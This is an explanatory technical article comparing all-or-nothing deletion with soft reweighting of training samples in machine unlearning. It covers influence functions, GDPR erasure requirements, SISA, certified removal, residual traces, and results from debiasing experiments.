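# Deleting or reweighting training data in machine unlearning: how the choice affects forgetting and accuracy

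## What does it mean to delete a training sample, and what does it mean to reweight it?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that some of its training data no longer influences it. Cao and Yang coined the term in 2015. Most of the early work was about privacy. When a person asks a company to erase their records, the company has to remove them from its models as well as its databases. Researchers have since used the same methods to repair faulty models. A model may favour one group of loan applicants over another, or give a wrong answer after a tiny change to its input. Removing the influence of the training samples behind the fault might fix it without the need to train a new model.

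Machine unlearning inherited binary removal, also known as hard weighting, from privacy work. Under this approach, an algorithm either deletes a training sample entirely or leaves it unchanged. In *Beyond Binary Erasure* (AAAI 2026), Qiao, Ding and colleagues argue that this wastes useful information when the goal is a fairer or more robust model. They propose soft reweighting, or soft weighting, which gives each sample its own continuous weight and so can weaken, keep or strengthen its effect.

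### Training, and training again without some of the data

Training starts from a set of n samples. A sample z is usually an input together with its right answer, such as a photograph and the label "dog". The model has parameters, written θ, which are the numbers that training adjusts. A loss function ℓ(z; θ) scores the model on one sample: the loss is small when the model gives the right answer with confidence and large when it does not. Training looks for the parameters with the smallest average loss:

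θ̂ = the θ that minimises (1/n) [ℓ(z₁; θ) + ℓ(z₂; θ) + … + ℓ(zₙ; θ)]

The hat marks the parameters at which training arrives. Every sample enters the sum once, with weight 1.

Unlearning divides the training samples into a forget set, which holds the samples to be unlearned, and a retain set, which holds the rest. The obvious way to unlearn is to train a new model on the retain set alone. This retrained model is the usual standard for complete forgetting. Retraining takes a lot of compute, so most methods start from the old model and try to approximate the retrained one with much less. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve the name "machine unlearning" for this goal. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, define the goal in nearly the same way but would call it "untraining". They keep "unlearning" for removing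 a whole concept or behaviour when the forget set contains only examples of it. The two papers use different names, but both take the retrained model as the reference when the task is to remove particular samples.

Two training runs on the same retain set end with slightly different parameters because the starting parameters and the order of the data are random. The reference for unlearning is therefore a distribution of retrained models, and formal unlearning guarantees limit how far an unlearned model's distribution may differ from it.

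A retrained model can still be right about samples it was not trained on. In an example from Triantafillou and colleagues, the forget set contains two circles and a star from a dataset of shapes. The retrained model still recognises the two circles because many others remain in the training data, but it gets the star wrong because few other stars remain. They measure memorisation of a sample as the chance that a model labels it correctly when it was in the training data, minus the chance when it was not. A photograph of a cat with the label "chair" scores high, because a model would not give that answer without having trained on the photograph.

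In *FaLW*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) removed 30% of the training images from CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small photographs in 100 classes, taking about equally from each class, and retrained an image classifier on the rest. It classified 59.11% of the removed images correctly and 59.74% of the ordinary test images, so the removed images had become like any other unseen photographs, as they should after forgetting. When the removed images came very unevenly from the classes, the retrained model's accuracy on them fell as low as 1.82%, presumably because hardly any images of the worst-hit classes were left to learn from. The right score for a forgotten sample is therefore seldom zero and depends on what remains in the training data.

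### Changing the weight of one sample

Deletion and reweighting are both changes to the training sum. Take one sample, number j, and add ε times its loss:

(1/n) [ℓ(z₁; θ) + … + ℓ(zₙ; θ) + ε ℓ(zⱼ; θ)]

Sample j was already in the sum once, so its total weight is now 1 + ε. At ε = −1 the added term cancels the original and the sample is gone. At ε = −0.5 it counts half as much as its neighbours. At ε = 0 nothing has changed, and at ε = +0.5 it counts one and a half times. Binary removal allows only −1 and 0, while soft reweighting allows the whole range. (The equation printed in *Beyond Binary Erasure* has the ε term inside the sum, where it would count n times over. The paper's update formulas fit the version given here.)

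In a toy example, the model is a single number θ, the samples are 2, 4 and 12, and the loss on a sample x is ½(θ − x)². With equal weights, the best θ is the mean, 6. The table shows how the best θ changes with the weight of the sample 12. Its last column gives the estimate from the influence function, which the next part derives.

| Weight change ε | Total weight of the sample 12 | Best θ after retraining | Estimate without retraining |
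|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 4.80 | 5.00 |
| 0 | 1 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| +0.5 | 1.5 | 6.86 | 7.00 |

Deleting the sample moves θ by 3, while halving its weight moves θ by 1.2, which is 40% of the full effect rather than half. This discrepancy is large with three samples but nearly vanishes with thousands in this example, because each sample then makes up a tiny part of the total.

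### The influence function

Measuring the effect of each of n training samples by deleting it and retraining the model would take n rounds of training. The influence function estimates these effects without retraining. It comes from the statistics of the 1970s and 1980s, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted it to modern machine learning.

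The derivation takes one step. At θ̂ the average loss is at its lowest, so its slope is zero in every direction. Changing the weight of sample j by ε adds a new slope, (ε/n) gⱼ. Here gⱼ is the gradient of sample j, the list of rates at which its loss rises as each parameter rises. The lowest point must therefore shift. If the parameters move by a small step Δ, the slope of the average loss changes by about HΔ, where H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that records how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. The new lowest point lies where the two slopes cancel:

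HΔ + (ε/n) gⱼ ≈ 0, and so Δ ≈ −(ε/n) H⁻¹ gⱼ

For deletion, ε = −1, the two minus signs cancel:

Δ ≈ (1/n) H⁻¹ gⱼ

Training moved the parameters in the direction that lowered the loss on sample j, so deleting the sample moves them back, in the direction of gⱼ. The inverse Hessian H⁻¹ adjusts the size of this shift. The same gradient produces a small shift where the average loss curves sharply, because moving the parameters would quickly raise the loss on the other samples, and a large shift in a flat direction. The factor 1/n is there because the deleted sample is one of n in the training set.

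Most people care less about parameters than about some metric f, such as an error rate or a gap between groups. By the chain rule of calculus, a small step Δ changes f by about ∇f · Δ, where ∇f lists how fast f rises with each parameter. Putting in the step for deletion gives the influence of sample j on f:

Iⱼ = (1/n) ∇fᵀ H⁻¹ gⱼ

(The raised T means that the two lists are multiplied entry by entry and the products summed.) Iⱼ is the predicted change in f if sample j is deleted. For any other weight change ε, the predicted change is −ε Iⱼ.

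When a metric should be low, a sample with negative influence on it is harmful and one with positive influence is helpful. For example, suppose the gap between two groups is 0.15 and a sample has Iⱼ = −0.0002. Deleting the sample should narrow the gap to 0.1498, halving its weight should narrow the gap by half as much, and raising its weight by half should widen the gap by 0.0001. *Beyond Binary Erasure* mistakenly describes a sample with positive influence on the test loss as detrimental. *Soft Weighted Machine Unlearning* (Qiao, Ding and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the same work, derives each influence step by step and treats a negative value as a gain from removal. Both versions omit the factor 1/n from the influence on metrics. This doesn't change the ranking of samples, but it matters when someone compares the sum of the influences with a gap of known size. *FairIF* (2022),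 an earlier fairness method, applies the same rule, with the same minus sign, to any smooth function of the parameters.

Notation also differs between papers. Koh and Liang put the added term outside the factor 1/n, so deleting a sample corresponds to ε = −1/n in their notation and ε = −1 in the notation used here. Both give the same estimate.

The derivation of the estimate assumes that training has reached the true minimum and that the loss is smooth and bowl-shaped (strictly convex). These assumptions hold for simple models with suitable regularisation but fail for deep networks. Koh and Liang tested the estimate by deleting samples and retraining. For a simple classifier of handwritten digits with 55,000 training images, they picked a misclassified test image and the 500 training images with the most influence on it, and the predicted changes in loss closely matched the real ones. For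 a small neural network that had not fully converged, they had to add a stabilising term to the Hessian, and the correlation between predicted and real changes was 0.86. For a loss function with a sharp corner, the estimate was far too large until they replaced the corner with a smooth curve.

Qiao and colleagues avoid the problem of deep networks by computing influence for the last layer only, treating the earlier layers as fixed. On the Adult dataset of census records, they report correlations of 0.97 or more between their estimates and the results of actual retraining. But these tests delete only one sample at a time. The influence function describes small, local changes, and Koh and Liang left open how to handle a large one, such as removing all the patients from one hospital. A scheme that shifts thousands of sample weights at once relies on the estimate for a much larger change than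 these tests cover.

### What counts as success

The target metric, f, is the metric that unlearning is meant to improve. In work on fairness, the most common choice is the demographic parity gap, which is the difference between two groups in their average predicted chance of the favourable outcome. If a model predicts an average chance of getting a loan of 0.60 for men and 0.45 for women, the gap is 0.15. The best value is zero, but reweighting can overshoot it. Weights with a predicted effect of −0.20 on this gap would change it to about −0.05, which favours women.

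Demographic parity does not take into account whether applicants would repay. Equal opportunity requires that, among people for whom the favourable answer is correct, the model gives that answer at the same rate in both groups. Qiao and colleagues use the difference between the two groups' average loss on those people as a proxy, because loss changes smoothly with the parameters while the rate of correct answers changes in jumps.

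For robustness, the target metric is loss under attack, which is the model's loss on inputs that an adversary has altered to fool it. Qiao and colleagues assume the attacker knows the model's parameters. A linear model separates its two classes with a flat boundary, so the shortest way to change its answer is to move the input straight toward that boundary. They move the input in this direction by its distance to the boundary multiplied by a factor γ. At γ = 1 the input lands exactly on the boundary, and any larger value moves it across.

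Utility is the model's performance on ordinary data, which unlearning should not harm. It is usually measured by test accuracy. Methods that need a gradient use the loss on a held-out set instead, for the same reason as with equal opportunity. Measuring utility helps to expose over-unlearning, where unlearning removes more than the goal required and so loses useful information or overcorrects.

Two further measures are common when forgetting itself is the goal. Forget accuracy is the share of the forget set that the model still gets right. Membership inference uses a model's outputs to guess whether a sample was in its training data. Neither result is very informative unless it is compared with the retrained model's. Yoon and colleagues point out that a language model can score near zero on questions about the forgotten material simply by refusing to answer, while a retrained model might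 well give a partly correct reply. The two measures are also not always independent. In the results of Yu and colleagues, forget accuracy and the membership inference score add up to 100 for every retrained model, to within a hundredth of a point, so the second figure adds almost no information for those models.

Neither measure can show whether a repair has worked, because a model may forget a sample completely and be no fairer. Qiao and colleagues use unlearning to improve the model, so they judge their method by the fairness gap, the loss under attack and test accuracy.

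### Two things that go by the name of reweighting

The word "reweighting" covers two different ideas in this literature, and a result about one need not hold for the other.

A target weight sets how much of a sample's effect should remain after unlearning. In the notation above, it is 1 + ε. A sample with a target weight of 0.5 should permanently influence the model, but less strongly than before. The natural reference is a model trained from scratch on the weighted sum. The ordinary retrained model is the special case where flagged samples have weight 0 and all others have weight 1. The weights of Qiao and colleagues start out as target weights that solve an optimisation problem, trading off the target metric against utility. *IFFair* (2025) also uses "sample reweighting" in this sense. It estimates each training sample's influence on a privileged and an unprivileged group, then chooses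 weights to reduce the bias between them.

An update weight sets how strongly an unlearning step acts on a sample, while the goal remains complete forgetting. For example, the method of Yu and colleagues compares the model's confidence on each flagged sample with its confidence on unseen samples of the same class. If the confidence is still too high, the weight rises towards 2 and strengthens the update; if it has dropped too low, the weight falls towards 0 and the update stops. The standard is still the retrained model. *Exploring Criteria of Loss Reweighting to Enhance LLM Unlearning* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies such weights for language models, where each token (a word or piece of a word) can have its own. In one scheme, the weight shrinks as the model becomes less likely to produce the token, so that the method does not keep suppressing what it has already removed.

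A target weight of 0 means that the sample should be removed completely, whereas an update weight of 0 means that the method should leave the sample alone for now, perhaps because the model has already forgotten it enough.

Some methods mix the two meanings. Qiao and colleagues compute ε as a change to the training sum, but they also use it in methods that unlearn by many small steps, where each step moves the parameters by −ε times a step size times the sample's gradient. With ε = −1 this is gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the forget set. With ε = −0.5 each step is half as long. To a first approximation, twice as many half-length steps cover the same distance, so the weight alone does not determine how much of the sample's influence remains. The step size and the stopping point matter as much. Qiao and colleagues mix the meanings again in fine-tuning, which continues training on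 the retain set. They give each retained sample ε = 1, which would double its weight in the training sum but is just an ordinary training step in a stepwise method.

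## Why did unlearning begin with all-or-nothing deletion, and when is it still required?

Binary removal suits privacy requests because a person who asks a company to erase a record wants all of it gone, not half.

According to *A Review on Machine Unlearning* (2024), Cao and Yang's 2015 method puts a layer of summations between the training data and the learning algorithm, so that the algorithm depends on a few totals rather than on individual records. To forget a record, the system updates the totals to which that record contributed. For example, a simple spam filter might store how many junk emails contain each word. To forget one of those emails, it subtracts one from the count of every word in it, which restores the counts to what they would have been without the email. Subtracting half as much would be just as easy, but it would leave half of the email's contribution in the filter.

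Neural networks do not fit this scheme because each training step starts from the parameters that earlier steps produced, so one record affects every later step. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, noted that nobody had an efficient way to train such networks from sums fixed in advance.

### What European regulators ask for

In the European Union, the right to erasure comes from Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It applies on six grounds, for example when people withdraw the consent a company relied on, or when the company used their data unlawfully. The five exceptions include freedom of expression, public health and legal claims. A company that violates this right can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

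The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, spent 2025 checking how organisations handle erasure requests. Its report, *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), draws on answers from 764 organisations, many of which anonymise records instead of deleting them. Some only mask part of a record or replace names with codes, which the EDPB does not accept as deletion. None of the seven recurring problems the report lists concerns trained models, so masking part of a record is at most an analogy for reducing its weight in training.

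The board commissioned a report that deals with models directly, though the report does not represent the board's official position. Shrishak (2025), in *Effective implementation of data subjects’ rights*, accepts retraining without the data as effective erasure but warns that approximate unlearning lacks strong guarantees. Shrishak also considers differential privacy, a way of training that mathematically limits how much any one record can affect the model. The limit is small but never zero, so the duty to unlearn remains. As a compromise, a company could train with differential privacy, delete the raw data on request, and retrain the model once enough requests have accumulated.

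The French data protection authority is more flexible about models. CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects' rights* calls for "realistic and proportionate solutions" and lets companies take disproportionate complexity and cost into account. The National Law Review reports that the rights still cover the model as well as the training data, unless the model counts as anonymous under the board's Opinion 28/2024. According to PPC Land's *CNIL finalizes recommendations for AI system development under GDPR*, companies may retrain periodically, so that one round of training can cover many requests. If retraining would be disproportionate, they must apply robust filters or other measures to the model's outputs.

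At least one regulator accepts less than immediate and complete removal. But periodic retraining still removes the whole record, only later, and an output filter keeps retained information out of the model's output. Halving a record's weight neither removes the record nor filters the output.

### Retraining only part of the model

Bourtoule and colleagues reduced the computation needed for retraining with a method called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training). It splits the training data into shards, with each record in exactly one shard, and trains a separate model on each shard, so each record influences only one model. The models vote on every answer. When a deletion request arrives, the company retrains only the model whose shard held the record.

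Slicing saves more time. Each model receives its shard one slice at a time, and the company saves the parameters before adding each slice. Suppose 100,000 records form 20 shards of 5,000, and each shard has 50 slices of 100. If the record to be deleted is in slice 30, the company loads the parameters saved before that slice and resumes training without the record. The other 19 models stay the same because they were not trained on it.

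Bourtoule and colleagues define unlearning as exact when training on a record and then unlearning it gives the same distribution of models as never training on it. The record must therefore contribute nothing, which is why they reject differential privacy as a substitute. They also leave out the repair of models damaged by malicious data, because restoring lost accuracy requires a much weaker guarantee than theirs. The case for exact deletion thus rested on privacy from the start, and it does not automatically apply to later work that deletes samples to repair bias. Giving the record partial weight would also save no compute here, since retraining a shard with the record at half weight takes as long as retraining it without the record.

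How much accuracy SISA loses depends on the task. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, it handled 8 deletion requests on a dataset of purchases 4.63 times as fast as full retraining, and 18 requests on photographs of house numbers 2.45 times as fast. Accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points in both cases. On ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs, it handled 39 requests only 1.36 times as fast, and the share of images with the right label among the model's top five guesses fell by 19.45 points because each shard's model had too little data to learn from. Starting from a network already trained on other data reduced the drop to about 2 points. Sharding also stops saving time once the number of requests reaches about three times the number of shards, or about 60 requests with 20 shards.

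Shrishak warns that deletion can hurt rare classes more than common ones, because real datasets are unbalanced and some people are more likely than others to ask for erasure.

*Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) shows that SISA's exactness guarantee holds only if people choose their deletion requests without looking at the models that earlier requests produced. Full retraining would divide the data into shards at random again, while SISA keeps the old division. If people respond to models that depend on the old division, their requests depend on it too, and the remaining shards no longer look like a fresh random draw. Choosing the shards independently of one another makes it possible to restore a guarantee.

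### What a partial weight leaves behind

A record with a small weight still has some influence, while a deleted record has none, as a weighted mean shows. Suppose 99 of 100 numbers average 0 and the other is 50. If the 50 has weight w and the others have weight 1, the mean is 50w / (99 + w), which is 0.50 at full weight. Reducing w brings the mean closer to 0, but it reaches 0 only when w is 0, which is the same as deleting the record.

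An attacker who knows the other 99 values can tell from any mean other than 0 that the record is still there. An attacker who also knows the weight can work out the record's value. At weight 0.5, the calculation is 0.2513 × 99.5 / 0.5 = 50. The company could make this harder by adding random noise to the mean before publishing it. The last column of the table shows how often the attacker can tell the weighted record from a deleted one, assuming that each is equally likely beforehand and that the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1.

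| Weight of the record at 50 | Weighted mean | Attacker's best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 99.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.251 | 89.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.050 | 60.0% |
| 0 | 0 | 50.0% |

At weight 0.1, the attacker is right only slightly more than half the time. But if the company answers the same question 100 times with fresh noise, the attacker can average the answers, which cuts the noise to a tenth and raises the accuracy above 99%. For a deleted record, the accuracy stays at 50% no matter how many answers the attacker averages.

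This is the simplest form of membership inference. Real attackers seldom know all the other training data, and most records are much less unusual than a 50 among values near 0. The records that stand out most are the ones a model has memorised, and a partial weight puts their owners at the most risk. Weights can still help an algorithm reach complete forgetting sooner, but the target weight has to be 0.

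### Certified removal

Exact unlearning demands identical distributions. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, relaxed this to distributions so close that no test can reliably tell them apart. A method provides certified removal if, for every training set, every sample in it and every set T of possible models:

e^(−κ) ≤ P(the unlearned model is in T) / P(the retrained model is in T) ≤ e^κ

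(Guo and colleagues write ε for the bound. It is κ here because ε already stands for a weight change.)

The set T can represent any test an attacker might run. For example, it could contain all the models that are suspiciously confident about one photograph. At κ = 0 the two distributions are identical and unlearning is exact. At κ = 0.1 the ratio must lie between about 0.90 and 1.11, so if 5% of retrained models fall in T, between about 4.5% and 5.5% of unlearned models can fall in it. A looser version allows a small extra probability δ that the bound fails.

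Guo and colleagues stress that unlearning must do more than bring a model's parameters close to those of a model retrained without the deleted data. In their example, each training record has a feature that no other record shares, and the model gives that feature a non-zero coefficient only if the record was in the training data. An unlearning method that makes the coefficient small but not zero still reveals that the record was used, as a small weight does in the example of the mean.

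For linear models with a smooth, convex loss, they achieve certified removal in two steps. The first is a Newton step, which is the influence-function update for deletion with the Hessian computed on the remaining data. In the earlier toy example with the samples 2, 4 and 12, the influence function estimated the best θ after deleting 12 as 4. With the Hessian of the two remaining samples, the step gives 6 − 6/2 = 3, the exact answer. The step is always exact for squared loss, so κ is 0. For other losses, it leaves a small error whose direction might reveal the deleted sample.

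In the second step, the company hides that error by adding a random term to the loss during the original training, so that random differences between models mask it. The error shrinks with the square of the number of training samples. But in the worst case it also grows in proportion to the number of removals, so a given amount of noise can mask the error from only a limited number of them.

In principle, adding noise could make a small weight qualify as well. Deleting the record needs no noise, but in the example of the mean, a company could certify a weight of 0.1 at κ = 0.1 by adding Laplace noise with an average size of about 0.5. That is as large as the record's whole effect at full weight.

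Guo and colleagues call certified removal a very strong standard and accept that weaker ones may satisfy the data's owner in practice. Their proof also does not cover a whole deep network, whose loss is not convex.

### Traces that survive deletion

Approximate deletion can pass the usual tests and still leave traces of the deleted data. In *The Unseen Threat*, Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026) looked for these traces by making tiny changes to deleted photographs. They define residual knowledge as the unlearned model's chance of recognising an altered copy of a photograph, divided by the retrained model's chance. If the unlearned model gets 60 of 100 copies right and the retrained model gets 40, the ratio is 1.5. A ratio above 1 suggests that the unlearned model still retains some information about the photograph.

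On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Hsu and colleagues unlearned half the training images of one class. When the forgotten images were altered too slightly for a person to notice, more than 7% of them showed residual knowledge. Fine-tuning on the retain set left about as much residual knowledge as the original model had. Gradient ascent pushed the ratio below 1 even for unaltered photographs, but it over-unlearned. The model got 61% of the forget set wrong, against 9% for the retrained model, and its test accuracy was 86.0% instead of 93.3%. Hsu and colleagues also propose a method that fine-tunes on the retain set while penalising the model for recognising altered copies of forgotten images. It suppressed residual knowledge more strongly than similar methods and kept test accuracy at 92.6%.

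One example is someone who opts out of a payment system that recognises faces or palms. If traces of that person's data remain, an attacker might find a slightly altered image that the system still accepts.

Part of the 7% figure may reflect randomness in training. The ratio compares one unlearned model with one retrained model, and two retrained models would also disagree on some altered photographs. The finding concerns approximate methods. Under exact unlearning, the unlearned model comes from the same distribution as the retrained one, so it has no systematic advantage on forgotten images.

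Even exact deletion can expose the deleted record to someone who saw the model before and after. In the example of the mean, deleting the record lowers the published mean from 0.50 to 0. The total has fallen from 50 to 0, so the deleted value was 50. Shrishak raises the same concern about people who can query a model before and after unlearning.

Deletion can also harm people who did not request it. Carlini and colleagues showed this in 2022 and called it the privacy onion effect. According to the summary in Cianfarani and Cohen's *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (2026), removing the records most exposed to membership inference made other records more exposed. This is probably because a record stands out only in comparison with the rest of the data. If a dataset of shapes contains two stars and one is deleted, the model can learn about stars only from the other.

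Cianfarani and Cohen describe how this could happen. Before releasing a model, a company lets people test it and request deletion of their data. Bob finds the model does not repeat his personal information, so he makes no request. The company then processes everyone else's requests and publishes the final model, which does repeat Bob's information, and by then he can do nothing about it. Lowering the weights of the most exposed records would presumably also shift some exposure to other records, but less than deletion would.

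### What unlearning costs as the forget set grows

Companies often cannot use all of their old training data when they unlearn, because there is too much of it or because privacy rules restrict access. Xie, Zhang and Li (2026), in *Efficient machine unlearning with minimax optimality*, worked out what this costs in accuracy. In their setting, the company has the trained model, the forget set and a random sample of the retain set, and it wants the parameters that best fit the retain set as a whole. For squared loss, the error of their method is at most, up to constant factors:

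√(p/N) + s d √(p/m)

Here p is the number of parameters, N the size of the retain set, m the number of retained samples still available, and s the forget set's share of all the data. The distance between the best parameters for the forget set and the best ones for the retain set is d. The first term is the error that full retraining would also have. The second is the error added by unlearning, which grows in proportion to the forget share. "Minimax" refers to the best result that any method can guarantee in the worst case. Xie and colleagues prove that no method with the same information can guarantee a smaller error, apart from constant factors, as long as the forget set is at most half of the data and s × d is at most 1.

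The next table applies the formula to a million samples, 100 parameters, 10,000 available retained samples and d = 1, with the constants set to 1.

| Forget share | Error of full retraining | Cost of unlearning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0101 | 0.0010 | 0.0111 |
| 10% | 0.0105 | 0.0100 | 0.0205 |
| 30% | 0.0120 | 0.0300 | 0.0420 |

Deleting 30% of the data hardly affects the error of full retraining, but it makes unlearning from a small sample much less accurate. The alternatives to unlearning from a small sample are worse. When 10% of the data must be forgotten, leaving the model unchanged gives an error of about 0.11, and training a new model on the 10,000 available samples gives about 0.10.

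The formula measures accuracy and does not guarantee privacy. Xie and colleagues designed their analysis for removing biased data or outliers, where the result may still depend on the forget set. The extra error comes from the missing retain data, not from deletion itself. When the whole retain set is available, their method for squared loss becomes the exact Newton step and gives the same parameters as retraining.

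## What goes wrong when samples are deleted to repair bias or fragility?

A person who requests erasure names the record to erase, but a developer who wants to repair a biased or fragile model must first find out which training samples caused the fault. The usual approach is to score every sample with an influence function and delete the worst ones completely. This works well when the harmful samples are simply wrong, for example because they have a false label, but less well when a sample that widens a fairness gap also contains information the model needs.

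### Evaluate, then remove

Qiao and colleagues call this approach "evaluation then removal". It has four steps:

1. Measure the target metric on a validation set, which is labelled data kept out of training.
2. Estimate each training sample's influence on that metric.
3. Rank the samples and put the most harmful ones in the forget set.
4. Delete the forget set, either by retraining or by changing the model's parameters directly.

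Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Model Debias with Machine Unlearning*, used these steps to remove bias from simple classifiers and deep networks. They mainly aimed to reduce counterfactual bias, which is how much the model's predicted probability changes, on average, when only one attribute of an input, such as gender, is changed. It ranges from 0 to 1. If a model gives a woman a 30% chance of a high income and an otherwise identical man a 45% chance, the bias for that pair is 0.15.

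They then take the K most harmful samples and change the parameters by

Δ ≈ (1/n) H⁻¹ (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_K)

This is the sum of the influence-function updates for deleting each sample in the forget set. (The formula printed by Chen and colleagues omits the factor 1/n.) Adding the updates assumes that the deletions are independent, which is only roughly true. For example, deleting one of two nearly identical samples makes the other matter more. To save time, Chen and colleagues compute the inverse Hessian once and, in deep networks, update only the last layer or the last few.

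They also tried two variants. One replaces each harmful sample with a counterpart that goes against the bias. The other leaves the training data unchanged and computes the update from a small outside set of counterfactual pairs. They compared all three methods on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which each digit nearly always appears in one particular colour. A model trained on these images tends to classify by colour rather than shape, which fails on test images with balanced colours.

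| Method | Test accuracy | Counterfactual bias | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.17% | 0.3735 | – |
| Delete harmful samples | 90.68% | 0.1182 | 36.87 |
| Replace them with counterparts | 91.18% | 0.1023 | 39.63 |
| Use outside pairs | 90.42% | 0.1051 | 0.059 |

(Chen and colleagues say that 99% of the training images in this test had the usual colour. But the original model's accuracy is the same as in their simplest test, where a linear classifier told 3s from 8s and the share was 95%.)

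Plain deletion raised accuracy by 25 points and cut the bias by two thirds. Both improved because colour did not help classify the test images. In the simplest test, the most harmful samples were digits in their usual colour, and the most helpful were among the 5% in other colours.

Reducing bias can lower accuracy on real data. In the Adult census records, gender is related to income in both the training and test data, so a model that ignores gender predicts income less accurately on the test data. When Chen and colleagues used outside pairs to reduce the gender bias from 0.0195 to 0.0005, accuracy fell from 85.40% to 81.89%. One of the methods they compared, which retrains the model, kept accuracy at 83.91% with a bias of 0.0016, so some of the loss was probably avoidable.

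They had more success on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, with a model that relied heavily on gender to predict blonde hair. Accuracy on the group it classified least accurately rose from 47.36% to 87.15%, while average accuracy fell only from 94.90% to 93.41%. This result also comes from outside pairs, so it is not evidence about deleting training samples.

The choice of metric also matters, because targeting a metric directly is not always the best way to improve it. On Colored MNIST, unlearning based on demographic parity reduced the demographic parity gap from 0.59 to 0.40. Unlearning based on counterfactual bias reduced the same gap to 0.15 and gave much higher accuracy.

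### Where deletion works well

Chhabra, Li and colleagues (2024) provide the best evidence for deletion in *What Data Benefits My Classifier?*, where they remove harmful samples and retrain. Their method deletes up to a set number of samples and stops early if no harmful ones remain.

The experiments covered deletions of up to 5% of the training data on four datasets: Adult, CelebA, a set of bank customers, and a set of social media posts labeled for toxicity. Deleting the samples with the worst influence on fairness made the models fairer, and deleting those with the worst influence on robustness made them more robust. Deleting the same number of samples at random improved neither. In a toy example with 150 training points, deleting 10 raised the robustness score from 0.01 to 0.42.

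Deleting the samples with the worst influence on test loss barely improved accuracy, except on the bank data, where accuracy rose by 10%. Chhabra and colleagues suspect that the other models were already about as accurate as they could be. The main results show each metric only for deletions meant to improve it, so they do not show how much accuracy models lost when samples were deleted to make them fairer.

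They do report both for their experiments with attacks. In one attack, an adversary tries to make the model less fair by adding training points with misleading labels close to selected targets. The added points amount to 10% of the training samples, and the defender deletes about 10%.

| Dataset | Gap after attack | Gap after deletion | Accuracy after attack | Accuracy after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
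| German (credit) | 0.268 | 0.005 | 66.5% | 65.0% |
| Compas (reoffending) | 0.168 | 0.048 | 65.2% | 65.4% |
| Drug (drug use) | 0.501 | 0.142 | 66.5% | 65.7% |

Deletion removed most of the gap and lowered accuracy by at most 1.5 points. Its results were less consistent against a second attack, which picks its targets at random. On the drug data, deletion narrowed the gap from 0.225 to 0.090 but lowered accuracy by 4.1 points. On Compas, where the attack had left a gap of only 0.060, deletion widened it slightly to 0.082.

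Deletion also helped when Chhabra and colleagues trained models on a stream of data in which a third of the labels were wrong. Deleting 10% of each batch improved accuracy on every dataset except the bank data. A sample with a false label is of little use in training, so little is lost by deleting it entirely.

### Harmful samples can still be useful

To find out what harm deletion does when the labels are correct, Qiao and colleagues removed training samples one at a time, retrained a linear model after each removal, and recorded how the fairness gap, the loss under attack and the test loss changed. They then ranked the samples by each change and compared the rankings using rank correlation, where 1 means that two rankings agree completely, −1 means that one is the reverse of the other, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

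On Adult, the rank correlation between a sample's effect on fairness and the change in test loss was −0.11, and for robustness it was −0.16. A sample's effect on fairness or robustness is therefore a very poor guide to its effect on accuracy. The negative correlations suggest that deletions that improve fairness or robustness have a slight tendency to raise the test loss. Qiao and colleagues found similar patterns on the other three datasets that Chhabra and colleagues used.

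They name three causes of over-unlearning. Invented figures for four samples illustrate them:

| Sample | Change in fairness gap if deleted | Change in test loss if deleted |
|---|---|---|
| A | −0.0020 | +0.0030 |
| B | −0.0018 | −0.0010 |
| C | −0.0002 | +0.0020 |
| D | −0.0001 | −0.0005 |

One reason deletion can lower accuracy is that a sample that harms fairness can still help accuracy. For example, sample A does the most damage to fairness, so a ranking by fairness puts it first for deletion, but deleting it also does the most damage to accuracy. Sample B is a better choice because deleting it improves both metrics, but a developer who scores the samples only on fairness cannot see how the two deletions would affect accuracy.

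Another cause is that deletion treats borderline samples like the worst ones. Deleting A and B narrows the gap by 0.0038 and raises the test loss by 0.0020. Deleting C as well narrows the gap by only another 0.0002 but doubles the increase in test loss. Qiao and colleagues add that gradient ascent acts on every sample in the forget set at once. By the time it has removed the influence of the worst samples, it may have made the model get borderline ones wrong and created a bias in the opposite direction. This is plausible, but the leave-one-out analysis cannot test it because it retrains the model for each deletion instead of using gradient ascent.

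The remaining cause is that most of the harmful samples, like sample D, stay in the training data. Qiao and colleagues report that about 70–75% of CelebA samples had scores on the harmful side, while existing methods delete about 20% of the data. With 62,497 training images, those methods would delete about 12,500 and keep more than 31,000 harmful ones. On Adult, the earlier version reports a harmful share of about 50% for fairness and 75% for robustness. Leaving these samples in place makes the repair too weak, so it is not over-unlearning in the usual sense. But it pushes developers to delete the worst samples completely when smaller changes to many samples might achieve more.

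Three quarters of a training set can be harmful because influence scores compare samples with one another. At the end of training, the gradients of all the samples add up to zero, because otherwise the average loss could still go down. Each influence score is a sample's gradient multiplied by the same set of numbers, (1/n) ∇fᵀ H⁻¹, so the scores also add up to zero, apart from a correction if training used regularisation. If 75% of the samples are harmful, the other 25% must be three times as strong on average to balance them. Most harmful samples are therefore only mildly harmful, and "harmful" means little more than "worse than the average sample".

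A developer could not fix this by deleting all of them, because that would throw away most of the data.

### How many samples to delete

The ranking has no natural cut-off, so the developer has to choose one. Qiao and colleagues used the influence-function update to delete increasing shares of the training data. Fairness and robustness improved until about 5% to 20% of the data had been deleted, depending on the dataset, and then levelled off, while accuracy kept falling. They report similar patterns for other unlearning methods.

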